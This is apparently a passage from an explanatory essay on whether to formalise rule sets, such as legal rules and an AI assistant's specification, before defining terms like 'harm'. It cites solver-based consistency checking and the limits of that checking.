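One argument for formalising a specification before defining its terms is that contradictory rules stay contradictory whatever the terms mean. It therefore makes sense to look for contradictions before defining "harm". A solver also doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which proposes formally verified law as a training signal for legal AI, uses a small checking program that the language model can't influence. If its solver reports that a set of formulas is unsatisfiable, that result is correct. One suitable task is checking a body of legal precedents, which is inconsistent if two opposing reasons each outrank the other.

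A solver can also identify which statements conflict. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system that checks an official explanation of an eligibility decision against formal versions of the legal rules. If the explanation conflicts with the rules, the system identifies a minimal set of rules and claims responsible for the conflict. The conflict shows that the explanation is inconsistent with the formalized rules, though the decision may still be correct.

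The argument for defining the basic terms first is that passing a consistency check shows so little, as the one-person model of the assistant rules demonstrated. Writing the formulas also requires decisions about meaning. Xie and colleagues kept the Model Spec in English because they feared that a translation would lose the differences between "may", "should" and "must". Whether the worried mother's case contains a conflict depends on how one reads "may". Apparent contradictions also take time to review, and the 221 reports contained only three real conflicts.

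For rules about benefits or access to a building, it is usually better to formalise the rules before defining their terms, because officials already have documents and procedures for deciding what most of the terms apply to. "Harm" has no such procedure, but the company can still start with the logic. The conflict over poisoning requests shows that rule 2 has to change, even without a precise definition of harm. The company needs that definition once it has narrowed rule 2 to harmless requests, because the assistant then has to decide whether incisions, bad investment tips and surprise parties are harmful.
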